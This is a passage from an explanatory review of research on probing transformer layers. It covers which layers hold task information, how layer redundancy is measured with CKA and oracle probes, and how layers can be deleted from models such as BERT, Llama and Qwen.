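For more direct evidence, they fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then set the vectors of strong magnets to zero, one layer at a time, choosing repelling magnets in early layers and attracting ones in late layers. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random tokens. The table shows the accuracy in per cent.

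| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The clearest support is at layer 2, where removing the magnets ruins tagging accuracy but affects sentiment accuracy little more than removing random tokens does. At layer 1, removing them also lowers sentiment accuracy to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

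The results for the late layers are harder to interpret, because tagging accuracy at layers 10 and 11 is exactly the same whether magnets or random tokens are removed. The most likely reason is that the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets at those layers, so there was almost nothing to remove. If so, the result is not evidence that tagging can work without the late layers. The reported starting accuracies, 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, may also have been swapped, because they imply that tagging improved when its vectors were zeroed.

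Fine-tuning also makes this question harder to answer, because it teaches the last layers to produce the answer to the task. In a BERT fine-tuned to find answers in a passage, the answer's tokens became more repelling than the rest from layer 9 onwards, with no significant difference in earlier layers. This may reflect where fine-tuning puts an answer more than where the original model handles meaning. Liu and colleagues ran these removal tests only on BERT and only in English, and they leave decoders to future work.

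## Which layers of current models hold the information for practical tasks?

Many people probe current models for practical tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, matching a query with a relevant passage, grading an answer or catching a false one. In decoders, the best single layer for such tasks is often between half and two-thirds of the way through the model. However, it is sometimes only slightly better than the last layer, and some tasks need later layers.

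### Sorting and matching texts

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark for text vectors. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which carries a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. For classification tasks, MTEB trains a small classifier on the frozen vectors. The other tasks use the vectors directly. Clustering groups texts whose vectors are close together, and reranking sorts candidate texts by how close their vectors are to the query's. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Average gains ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

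Newer models gain less from probing somewhere other than the last layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* tests nine decoders on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. It averages the token vectors of each text and trains a linear probe on the average. The table shows the last layer's accuracy and how many points are gained by probing elsewhere in the model. "Normalised copy" means the rescaled residual stream that goes into a layer's feed-forward part.

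| Model | Last layer (%) | Residual stream at 60% depth | Normalised copy at 60% depth | Best position anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
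| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The best depth for the normalised copy was around 70% in Qwen3 and 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. But in the residual stream, which most studies probe, moving from the last layer to 60% depth adds only half a point on average, and even the best layer in each model adds only about one point. The choice of vector within a layer can therefore matter more than the choice of layer. One possible reason is that a plain average gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, and normalisation evens out the lengths. The 60% rule was chosen after seeing results on these same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be somewhat smaller.

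The different tasks may explain part of the gap between the two studies. A trained classifier can ignore directions unrelated to the label. Clustering and reranking compare whole vectors, so irrelevant information in the last layer affects the result.

### Why the last layer falls behind

A decoder multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives each possible next token a score. Suppose a film review so far ends with "I fell asleep twice." The next token is probably the start of another sentence, such as "The" or "I". The last layer has to represent those candidates, and the reviewer's opinion matters there only if it changes their odds. Earlier layers also produce hidden states that later tokens can use through attention. No token attends to the last layer's output, so training does not favor keeping information there for later use.

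Skean and colleagues also suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar account with three phases. Early layers mix information widely between tokens, middle layers compress it and mix little, and late layers refine it for the output. On this account, tasks that represent a text as a vector work best with intermediate layers, while text generation benefits from the full depth.

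Image models provide a partial test of this explanation. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to the last layer in four models that do not predict the next piece of an image, but peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which does. They conclude that training a model to predict the next piece causes the peak in the middle. But it cannot be the only cause, because BERT does not predict the next token and its intermediate layers also did better than its last.

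The best layer also seems to depend on how closely the new task matches the model's training. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* reports that several kinds of image model did best at intermediate layers when the test images differed greatly from the training images, as hand-drawn sketches do. After researchers fine-tuned one of these models on the new images, its accuracy increased steadily towards the last layer. The last layers therefore seem to suit the task the model was most recently trained on.

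### Compression and expansion in the middle

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured three properties of the hidden states. The first, prompt entropy, describes how widely the token vectors of one text spread out. They stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, and take

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λₖ

Each pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of their main directions. The entropy is 4 bits if the vectors spread evenly over 16 directions and zero if they all lie along one. The second property is curvature, the average angle by which the path through successive tokens' vectors turns. The third is invariance, how similar the vectors remain after small changes to the text, such as swapped characters.

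All three measures correlated closely with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. Pythia's entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues infer that these layers discard irrelevant detail while keeping what tasks need. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because neighbouring layers have similar values on any measure, so two smooth curves from one model can easily match. BERT and Mamba both did better at intermediate layers even though BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little.

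*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces the dip to the first token of the input, whose vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers of many decoders, so the dip may not reflect lost detail. For example, if a text has twenty tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the first vector supplies 10,000 of the 10,019 units of squared length. The entropy is then close to zero however much the other nineteen vectors differ.

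Another geometric measure even shows an expansion. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. They ran 20-token passages through five decoders with 32 layers each and compared the last-token vectors of different passages. The estimate uses distances between neighbours. On a line, the distance from a point that takes in twice as many neighbours is about twice as long. In d dimensions, it is only about 2^(1/d) times as long, or 1.07 times for ten dimensions. The closer this ratio is to one, the higher the dimension.

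Each vector had 4,096 numbers, but the vectors' intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four models, the dimension rose from around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20, a span of roughly 20% to 60% of the depth. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from layer 17 to 23. The dimension stayed low when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it had no peak in an untrained model. The rise therefore depends on what the model has learned about ordinary text.

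During this phase, small neural-network probes nearly reached their best accuracy at detecting swapped words, swapped clauses and out-of-place words, while sentence length became harder to decode. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also plateaued there, but their accuracy stayed high through the later layers, so the middle layers were good enough for these two tasks but not clearly better than the last layer.

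The expansion does not contradict the entropy dip, because prompt entropy compares tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared different texts. The tokens within a text can become more alike while the texts become easier to tell apart. Models also tended to predict the next token better when the peak began earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and average next-token loss). This is at most weak evidence, since it comes from only five models, each tested on three collections of text.

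### What words mean to people

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used human ratings to test in more detail where meaning is readable. Their 58 measures of English words included how often a word occurs, how pleasant it seems, how concrete it is and how early people learn it. They trained linear regression probes on every layer of five encoders with 24 layers each and five decoders with 24 to 64. Their main score was selectivity, defined here as the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) minus its R² on shuffled ratings.

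The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any combination of model and measure. Probes could read frequency and similar usage properties in earlier layers, and emotional, sensory and social properties in later ones. This order was fairly consistent across models, though the position and width of the peaks varied. Qwen3-32B had sharp peaks in the middle layers, while RoBERTa-large stayed close to its best over a wide range of layers.

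Tikhomirova and Wulff also compared three ways of getting a vector for a word. They gave the model the word alone, placed it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from the web. Using context raised median selectivity by 0.112, and averaging over sentences worked best. Context also changed where the information seemed to be. The selectivity curves across layers were uneven and peaked later for words alone, while context made them flatter, with 80–90% of the peak selectivity available through much of the model. These differences were as large as those between models, so two studies can disagree about the best layer because one used isolated words and the other used words in context.

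The choice of score also affects the result, at least for encoders. The last fifth of their layers contained the best layer in 7% of cases by selectivity and 30% by plain R². For decoders, the figure was below 1% on both scores. Selectivity subtracts a probe's R² on shuffled ratings, which was always negative because the probes fitted noise and then predicted worse than a simple average would. Subtracting this negative number raises a layer's selectivity more if its probe overfits more. The evidence that the last layers are rarely the best is therefore much stronger for decoders than for encoders.

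### Truth, arithmetic and the model's own answers

Some studies of truth test whether a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones in the input, while others test whether it can detect that the model's own answer is wrong.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to classify statements as true or false from the last token at every layer. They tested four Llama and Gemma models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. For equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, the probes scored well only from much later layers. With two cities instead of five, they scored well early, probably because the model could check two separate facts without counting.

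Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to zero, meaning the probes consistently rated false statements above true ones. These probes may detect only whether two place names belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. When the names belong together, a plain statement is true and a negated one is false. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. Probes on layers 4 and 16 can therefore score equally well on plain statements, although only the layer 16 probe also works on negated ones.

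*DePass* (2025) also tested true and false inputs, using linear probes on Llama and Qwen models. The probes' accuracy improved with depth and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers. This trend does not fit the idea that accuracy peaks in the middle layers and then declines.

Middle layers work better for probing whether a model's own answers are correct. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so a probe could not succeed from answer length alone, for example. They probed from layer 10 upwards, using a small neural network and several linear methods.

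| Model | Best layer, neural network | AUROC | Best layer, linear probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 0.76 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 0.69 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20 | 0.73 | 11 | 0.63 |

The neural network probe did best at about half the depth in all three models. But in Qwen2.5, a linear probe did best nine layers earlier, so the best layer depends partly on the type of probe. On two other sets of questions, without further training, the neural network probe's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, which is better than chance but far too low to rely on alone. In five of these six tests, it beat a conventional probe that predicted correctness directly from the end of the answer.

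### Using several layers instead of choosing one

Since the best layer changes with the task, the model and even the probe, some recent systems learn which layers to use during training. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* describes classifiers that run on a model's hidden states while it is answering a user. They first combine the token vectors within each layer, then combine the layer vectors. Like the GridLoc probe of Niu and colleagues, the smaller version computes new weights for each text. It does this with a simple scoring function, while a larger version uses attention for both steps.

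On ToxicChat, a set of toxic and harmless user prompts, plain pooling over all tokens and layers of Llama 3.2 3B gave an F1 of 73.5. The scoring function raised this to 80.5 and the attention version to 84.5. Learning what to combine clearly helped, but these comparisons don't show whether combining several layers works better than using the best single layer. The closest comparison for that is with SentriLlama, an earlier system that cuts the same model off at one selected layer and trains a classifier there. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

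| Method | Added parameters | Film reviews (IMDB) | Short film comments (SST-2) | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selected layer | 0.003–1.2 million | 95.8 | 95.9 | 82.2 |
| All layers, scoring function | 0.1 million | 95.1 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| All layers, attention | 35 million | 95.2 | 95.4 | 87.7 |

The selected layer is slightly better on both film tasks, where accuracy is already high. On the emotion task, using all layers gains 2.4 points with the scoring function and 5.5 with attention. Some of that gain may come from better weighting of tokens, and the attention version is also large enough to learn much of the task itself. The speed advantage over a separate safety model is clearer. A request took 26 milliseconds with the model alone, 31 with the scoring function and 40 with attention, compared with 88 to 123 when a separate safety model checked the prompt first.

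A simpler approach is to train one probe per layer and average their raw scores. *HalluTracer* (2026) uses this to predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model starts writing it. Across six models and four benchmarks, it had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 cases. Including more layers helped even with equal weights. In a separate test under 18 conditions, the plain average came within 0.72 AUROC points (on a scale of 100) of a linear combination with fitted weights. Averaging probably helps because the probes make partly different errors.

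In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a small set of layers. They wanted small models to grade solutions to mathematics and science problems as the much larger DeepSeek-V3 would. DeepSeek-V3 rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency. Li and colleagues trained probes on each layer of four Qwen3 and Llama models to predict these ratings. They ranked the layers, started with the best one and added others from the top five only if the score improved.

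The probes did far better than prompting the same small models for a rating. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 1.7B separated good solutions from bad ones by factual accuracy with an F1 of 50 when prompted and 87 with a probe. Adding layers seldom helped. Li and colleagues list the best setup for 30 combinations of quality, dataset and type of rating, and 26 of these setups use only one layer. The other four use two layers each, all on the same dataset of school mathematics problems.

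Thirteen of the single-layer winners come from Qwen3 1.7B, which has 28 layers. They range from layer 2 to layer 24, with a median of 16, or 57% of the depth. The exact layers are uncertain because the datasets were small. Li and colleagues discarded most of the examples to balance the ratings, leaving only 17 test solutions for fluency on the school problems. One of the four two-layer winners, a combination of layers 1 and 11, comes from that test.

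The selected probes also transferred poorly. When Li and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3 1.7B on one mathematics dataset and tested them on another, the F1 for separating good solutions from bad ones fell from 72–93 to 24–63. Some of these scores were below what guessing would give on balanced data, though Li and colleagues describe the transferred scores as comparable to the originals.

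## How do probes identify layers that are redundant for a task?

If a probe on one layer predicts a label as well as a probe on all of them, the other layers look redundant for the task. But researchers use "redundant" in three senses:

- The layer is sufficient. A probe on it alone scores nearly as well as an oracle probe, which sees all layers at once.
- The layer adds nothing to the others. The oracle probe scores just as well without it.
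- The layer is removable. The running model performs nearly as well after someone deletes it.

A layer can be redundant for a probe but still necessary to the model. Suppose a model replies to film reviews, and a probe can tell whether a review is positive with 90% accuracy from layer 4, from layer 5 or from both together. Each layer is sufficient for the probe, and neither adds anything to the other. But if layer 5 also determines which language the model replies in, it is not removable, because without it the model would answer in the wrong language.

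In the same model, layer 2's update might be close to zero, so deleting the layer would change almost nothing. Layer 2 is then removable, but it is not sufficient if the opinion only becomes readable at layer 4, because a probe on layer 2 would perform at chance.

Two layers can also be useless to a probe separately and sufficient together. Suppose every review contains either "good" or "bad", and half of each kind have "not" in front. If one layer holds only the adjective and another only the "not", neither helps to predict the opinion, but a nonlinear probe on both can work it out. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains the terms for such cases. Information is redundant if both sources contain it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when the sources are combined. For two layers A and B,

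information in A alone = redundant + unique to A

what A adds to B = unique to A + synergistic

A probe trained only on a layer whose information is all redundant does well, but adding that layer to the other layers doesn't improve the probe's performance. Synergistic information is useful only in combination with other layers, so a probe fails on a layer that has only this kind, even though adding the layer to the others improves performance a lot.

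Neither quantity shows whether a layer can be removed. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) tests this by deleting one layer at a time from two 80-layer models and measuring how much worse each model then predicts text.

### Similar layers

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied BERT-base and XLNet-base, which both have twelve layers above the embeddings. They first measured general redundancy, which does not depend on a task, by how similar the layers are.

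Their measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran about 44,000 tokens of text through each model, stacked each layer's vectors as the rows of a matrix, and subtracted the average of each column. For two layers with matrices X and Y,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each layer had only one number per token, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two. For longer vectors, it is high when the tokens form a similar pattern in both layers. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that rotating all of a layer's vectors together, or stretching them by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged. It adds that CKA does not identify which features two layers share.

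Neighbouring layers were very similar, except for layers 11 and 12. Dalvi and colleagues infer that the encoded information changes gradually from layer to layer, and suspect that the last layer specialises in the training objective. Some similarity is expected because each layer only adds an update to the vectors it receives.

In larger models, similar layers can also be further apart. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters had 3.6 to 15.9 times as many highly similar non-adjacent pairs of layers as adjacent ones. Methods that merge only neighbouring layers would miss most of these similar pairs. The result is consistent with the earlier finding, because a 32-layer model has 15 times as many non-adjacent pairs (465) as adjacent ones (31). An adjacent pair may still be more likely to be similar than a non-adjacent one.

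Two very similar layers can differ in the information that a task needs. Suppose one layer's vectors vary along a single direction, with a variance of 100. The next layer keeps that direction and adds an unrelated one, with a variance of 1, that encodes the label. The CKA between them is 100/√(100² + 1²), or 0.99995, yet a probe can predict the label only from the later layer.

A few large values in the hidden states can also make layers look more alike. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of hidden states in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. The directions were almost identical across early layers, even those more than 15 layers apart, but much of the similarity came from a single position in the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, ignoring the largest outlier barely changed the similarities.

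*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) shows when similarity between layers implies redundancy for a task. If the vectors of two layers point in nearly the same direction, the best predictions from each must also be close, provided that a small change in a vector can only change the best prediction by a limited amount. The guarantee weakens as that limit rises. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, and the average cosine distance between the layers (one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors) is just under 0.01. If the prediction can change no faster than the vector, the average squared difference between the two predictions is below 0.08. If it can change ten times as fast, the bound rises to 8, which guarantees nothing because the squared difference cannot exceed 1.

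CKA is also an unreliable guide to which layers can be removed. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing a layer to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layer chosen using CKA raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 9.6%. Another method was to find layers that could be swapped with each other with little effect on the output. Deleting the layer chosen this way raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

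### Comparing each layer with an oracle probe

To measure redundancy for a task, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer and an oracle probe on all thirteen sets of vectors concatenated, for a total of 9,984 inputs. They called a layer redundant for the task if its own probe reached at least 99% of the oracle's score, meaning that the layer was sufficient by itself. In BERT, for example, the oracle tagged 95.2% of parts of speech correctly, so a layer needed 94.2% to pass. They point out that two layers can both pass without being identical or representing the information in the same way.

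They used four word-level tasks and seven sentence-level ones. The word-level tasks included supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,272 detailed grammatical labels, and chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases. The table shows which layers passed, based on their scores.

| Task | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2–12 | 1–9 |
| Word meaning classes | 2–12 | 1–9 |
| Supertagging | 4–12 | 2–11 |
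| Chunking | 4–11 | 2–8 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 8–12 | 7–12 |
| Same meaning, news sentences (MRPC) | 11–12 | 8–12 |
| Same meaning, questions (QQP) | 11–12 | 5–12 |
| Degree of similarity (STS-B) | 11–12 | 9–12 |
| Sentence follows from or contradicts another (MNLI) | 11–12 | 7–12 |
| Passage answers a question (QNLI) | 11–12 | 7–12 |
| Sentence follows from another (RTE) | none | 10–12 |

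On word-level tasks, BERT has up to 11 sufficient layers and XLNet has up to 10. On sentence-level tasks, BERT usually has only two. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that information about individual words is spread across the network, while sentence-level tasks need long-range context that only the higher layers provide.

However, a single layer can score higher than the oracle, so the oracle's score is not an upper limit. On parts of speech, every BERT layer from 2 to 11 beat the oracle, and layer 6 reached 96.3%. The extra inputs must have made the oracle overfit or train less well. In another run, accuracy rose from 95.7% with all 9,984 numbers to 96.2% with only 792 of them, selected to avoid near-duplicates. Dalvi and colleagues trained every probe for the same number of rounds with the same regularisation, which may not have suited the largest probe.

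A weak oracle makes the threshold easier to pass. On supertagging, nine BERT layers reached at least 99% of the oracle's score, but only five reached at least 99% of the best single layer's score.

An oracle probe also has more room to memorise than a smaller one. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) compared an oracle part-of-speech probe, trained on all of BERT's neurons, with one trained on 400 selected neurons. Both were about 96% accurate, but selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on arbitrary labels, was 14 points for the oracle probe and 32 for the smaller one. The number of neurons that seem redundant also depended heavily on how much accuracy loss was allowed. For supertagging, the probe needed 1,500 neurons to come within half a point of the oracle probe's accuracy, but only 698 to come within two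 points.

A 99% threshold can be too fine for a small test set to measure reliably. RTE has 277 test examples, so a layer can make only about two more mistakes than the oracle and still pass. BERT's best layer scored 66.4% and the oracle 69.3%, a difference of eight examples. Each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so BERT may well have a sufficient layer for RTE even though none met the threshold.

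Other papers use "oracle" differently. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, it means the best single position in the model, chosen after seeing the test scores.

### Why the two kinds of task are hard to compare

Dalvi and colleagues probed the original BERT and XLNet for word-level tasks. For sentence-level tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on each task and then probed the vector of its special marker token. They considered fine-tuning essential because the marker has to learn to represent the whole sentence.

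Fine-tuning can change which layers look redundant. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to compare the marker's vectors across layers. In ALBERT, a 24-layer relative of BERT, similarity declined gradually as layers got further apart before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a task, the layers formed two distinct groups, roughly the first ten and the last fourteen, with high similarity within each group but not between them. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on nearly all twelve tasks. ELECTRA, which learned to detect replaced words instead of filling in missing ones, mostly did not.

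Phang and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the marker's vector at each layer. At every layer, these classifiers did far worse on the original models than on the fine-tuned ones. The layers that Dalvi and colleagues found sufficient for sentence-level tasks may therefore mainly be those where fine-tuning made the answer readable.

The results also depend on which token the probe reads. At layer 0, the marker's vector is the same for every input, so a probe on it always gives the same answer. In BERT, that answer was right for 50.9% of the film reviews. A word's own vector already identifies the word at layer 0, and part-of-speech tagging scored 89.6% there. The sentence-level tasks may need higher layers partly because information from the words takes several layers to reach the marker. A probe on the average of the word vectors might have predicted the same labels at lower layers.

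Comparisons between BERT and XLNet on the same task are safer, since Dalvi and colleagues treated both models alike. Across the seven sentence-level tasks, XLNet had 38 sufficient layers and BERT had 15. XLNet seems to make sentence-level answers readable in earlier layers than BERT does, at least after fine-tuning.

### LayerSelector

Dalvi and colleagues used the oracle comparison to save computation. Their procedure, LayerSelector, looks for the lowest layer at which a cumulative probe on concatenated layers comes within 1% of the oracle. The model then only needs to run up to that layer.

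The definition of "within 1%" can change which layer is selected. In the invented model from the section on cumulative probing, the cumulative scores are 85% at layer 2 and 86% at layer 3, and the oracle also scores 86%. A tolerance of one percentage point selects layer 2. A threshold of 99% of the oracle's score, or 85.14%, selects layer 3. Layer 2 misses that threshold by 0.14 points, which is one or two answers in a test set of 1,000 examples. No layer of that model is sufficient alone by either rule, because the best single-layer score is 82%.

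The table shows the average results for the two real models. The number of layers includes the embeddings, so the maximum is 13.

| Model and tasks | Layers kept | Oracle score (%) | Score after selection (%) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 5.3 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 2.8× |
| XLNet, word-level | 2.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 6.2× |
| BERT, sentence-level | 11.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 1.1× |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 8.1 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 1.6× |

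For parts of speech in BERT, LayerSelector kept only the embeddings and layers 1 and 2, which reduced the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. Dalvi and colleagues then discarded most of the remaining vector positions as duplicates or irrelevant to the task. The final probe used 300 numbers per word and was 93.9% accurate, compared with the oracle's 95.2%.

Concatenation sometimes made LayerSelector keep more layers than necessary. BERT's layer 4 passed the 99% threshold by itself on both supertagging and chunking, but LayerSelector kept everything up to layer 7 for supertagging and layer 6 for chunking. The extra inputs again seem to have lowered the cumulative probe's score. Using layer 4 alone would have let the model stop earlier on both tasks.

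The loss on new text can also exceed the 1% tolerance. For sentence-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues made their choices on a held-out part of the training data and reported scores on separate examples. On film-review sentiment, BERT's score fell from 90.6% to 88.2%, more than twice the intended limit.

Anyone who needs only the label gets these speed-ups, because the probe replaces the rest of the model. But a model cut off at layer 2 can no longer fill in missing words, its original task, so the speed-ups do not show that the upper layers can be removed.

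### Leaving out one layer at a time

LayerSelector can only discard layers from the top. A researcher can test whether any layer adds something to the others by retraining the oracle probe without that layer and comparing the scores. This takes a new probe for every layer except the last, where the drop in score is the layer's differential score, which is zero in the invented model.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* runs this test on four models. Its classifiers predict whether a Wikipedia passage was probably in the model's training data, which would allow the model to continue the passage from memory. The model processes each prompt once with the passage and once without it. At each selected layer, the method subtracts one last-token hidden state from the other and projects the difference onto one fixed direction, which gives the classifier a single number per layer. The table shows how the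 classifier's AUROC changed when the researchers retrained it without one layer's number.

| Model | AUROC with all selected layers | Without the best single layer | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.859 | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.069 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.793 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.784 | +0.014 | −0.003 | +0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.930 | +0.042 | −0.006 | +0.042 |

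The drops are all tiny, so no layer's number was irreplaceable. For Llama, the two reported results for removing layer 17 conflict (+0.014 and −0.003), but both are small.

The rises suggest that the extra number made the classifier overfit. With only 250 passages, an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the size of the rises is uncertain and the small falls could easily be noise. The best layer is also unstable. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was layer 14 here but layer 10 in another test that used more detailed features and 50 passages.

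The test also covers only a small part of what each layer contains. Each hidden state in these models has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, but the classifier uses only one number derived from them. In Mistral 7B, a classifier on the last layer's full vectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on a subset of 50 passages, compared with 0.86 in the table. A layer could therefore hold unique information that its single number leaves out.

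Removing layers one at a time cannot detect information that several layers share. If layers 8 and 9 both contain the answer and no other layer does, the model can still do the task after losing either one, but not after losing both. Removing several neighbouring layers at once, as Kyriakou and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

The paper cautions that its test concerns the classifier's features, not what the model needs for its computation. Leaving out one layer's number never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.006, but in a further experiment on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, adding a little random noise to the hidden states at layer 6 while the model was running lowered it from 0.948 to 0.648. Noise at layer 6 also affects the layers after it, whereas leaving out a number only removes it from the classifier's input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same amount of noise at layer 28, near the end of the model,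 lowered the AUROC by only 0.001.

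## Can the layers that look redundant be removed?

Researchers have deleted a quarter or more of the layers from some decoders with little loss on multiple-choice tests. But the same deletions can ruin a model's summaries or arithmetic, and probe scores don't predict this.

### What deletion does to later layers

A probe reads a hidden state and leaves the model as it was. Deleting a layer changes the input to every layer after it. Let h stand for the hidden states of all tokens, and uₗ(h) for the update that layer l computes from them. In the full model, the hidden states after layer l + 1 are

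hₗ₊₁ = hₗ₋₁ + uₗ(hₗ₋₁) + uₗ₊₁(hₗ)

Without layer l, the next layer receives hₗ₋₁ instead of hₗ, and the result is

h′ₗ₊₁ = hₗ₋₁ + uₗ₊₁(hₗ₋₁)

Deleting layer l removes its update from the sum and changes the input to layer l + 1, which then computes a different update. Each later layer can add further error. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) expected early layers to be harder to delete than late ones because more layers depend on them.

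A layer that is sufficient for a probe, or that adds nothing to it, may therefore still be impossible to delete.

### Choosing which layers to delete

The cheapest methods look for layers that barely change the direction of the hidden state. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their measure block influence:

BIₗ = 1 − average of cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ)

The average is over all tokens in a sample of text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between a token's vectors before and after the layer. The layers with the lowest scores are deleted.

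Gromov and colleagues delete a run of n consecutive layers instead. They compare the last token's vector before and after the run by angular distance:

d(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ) = arccos(cos(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ)) / π

The angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. A cosine of 0.95 gives an angular distance of 0.10 and a block influence of 0.05. The researchers average the distance over many texts and choose the run of layers with the smallest average.

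Both measures cover only the first kind of damage, the lost update, relative to the vector already there. This favours deleting late layers, because in modern decoders the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so an update of the same size turns it less. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model its length grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. If each update has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum so far, the cosine between the vector before and after the next update is 0.95 after ten updates and 0.99 after fifty. Late layers can therefore have low scores even before training.

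The direct alternative is to delete each layer in turn and measure the rise in perplexity, as in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*:

ΔPPLₗ = perplexity without layer l − perplexity of the full model

This includes both kinds of damage, but it requires a separate run for each layer, and the result applies only to the text and score the researcher chose.

### Deleting a quarter of a model

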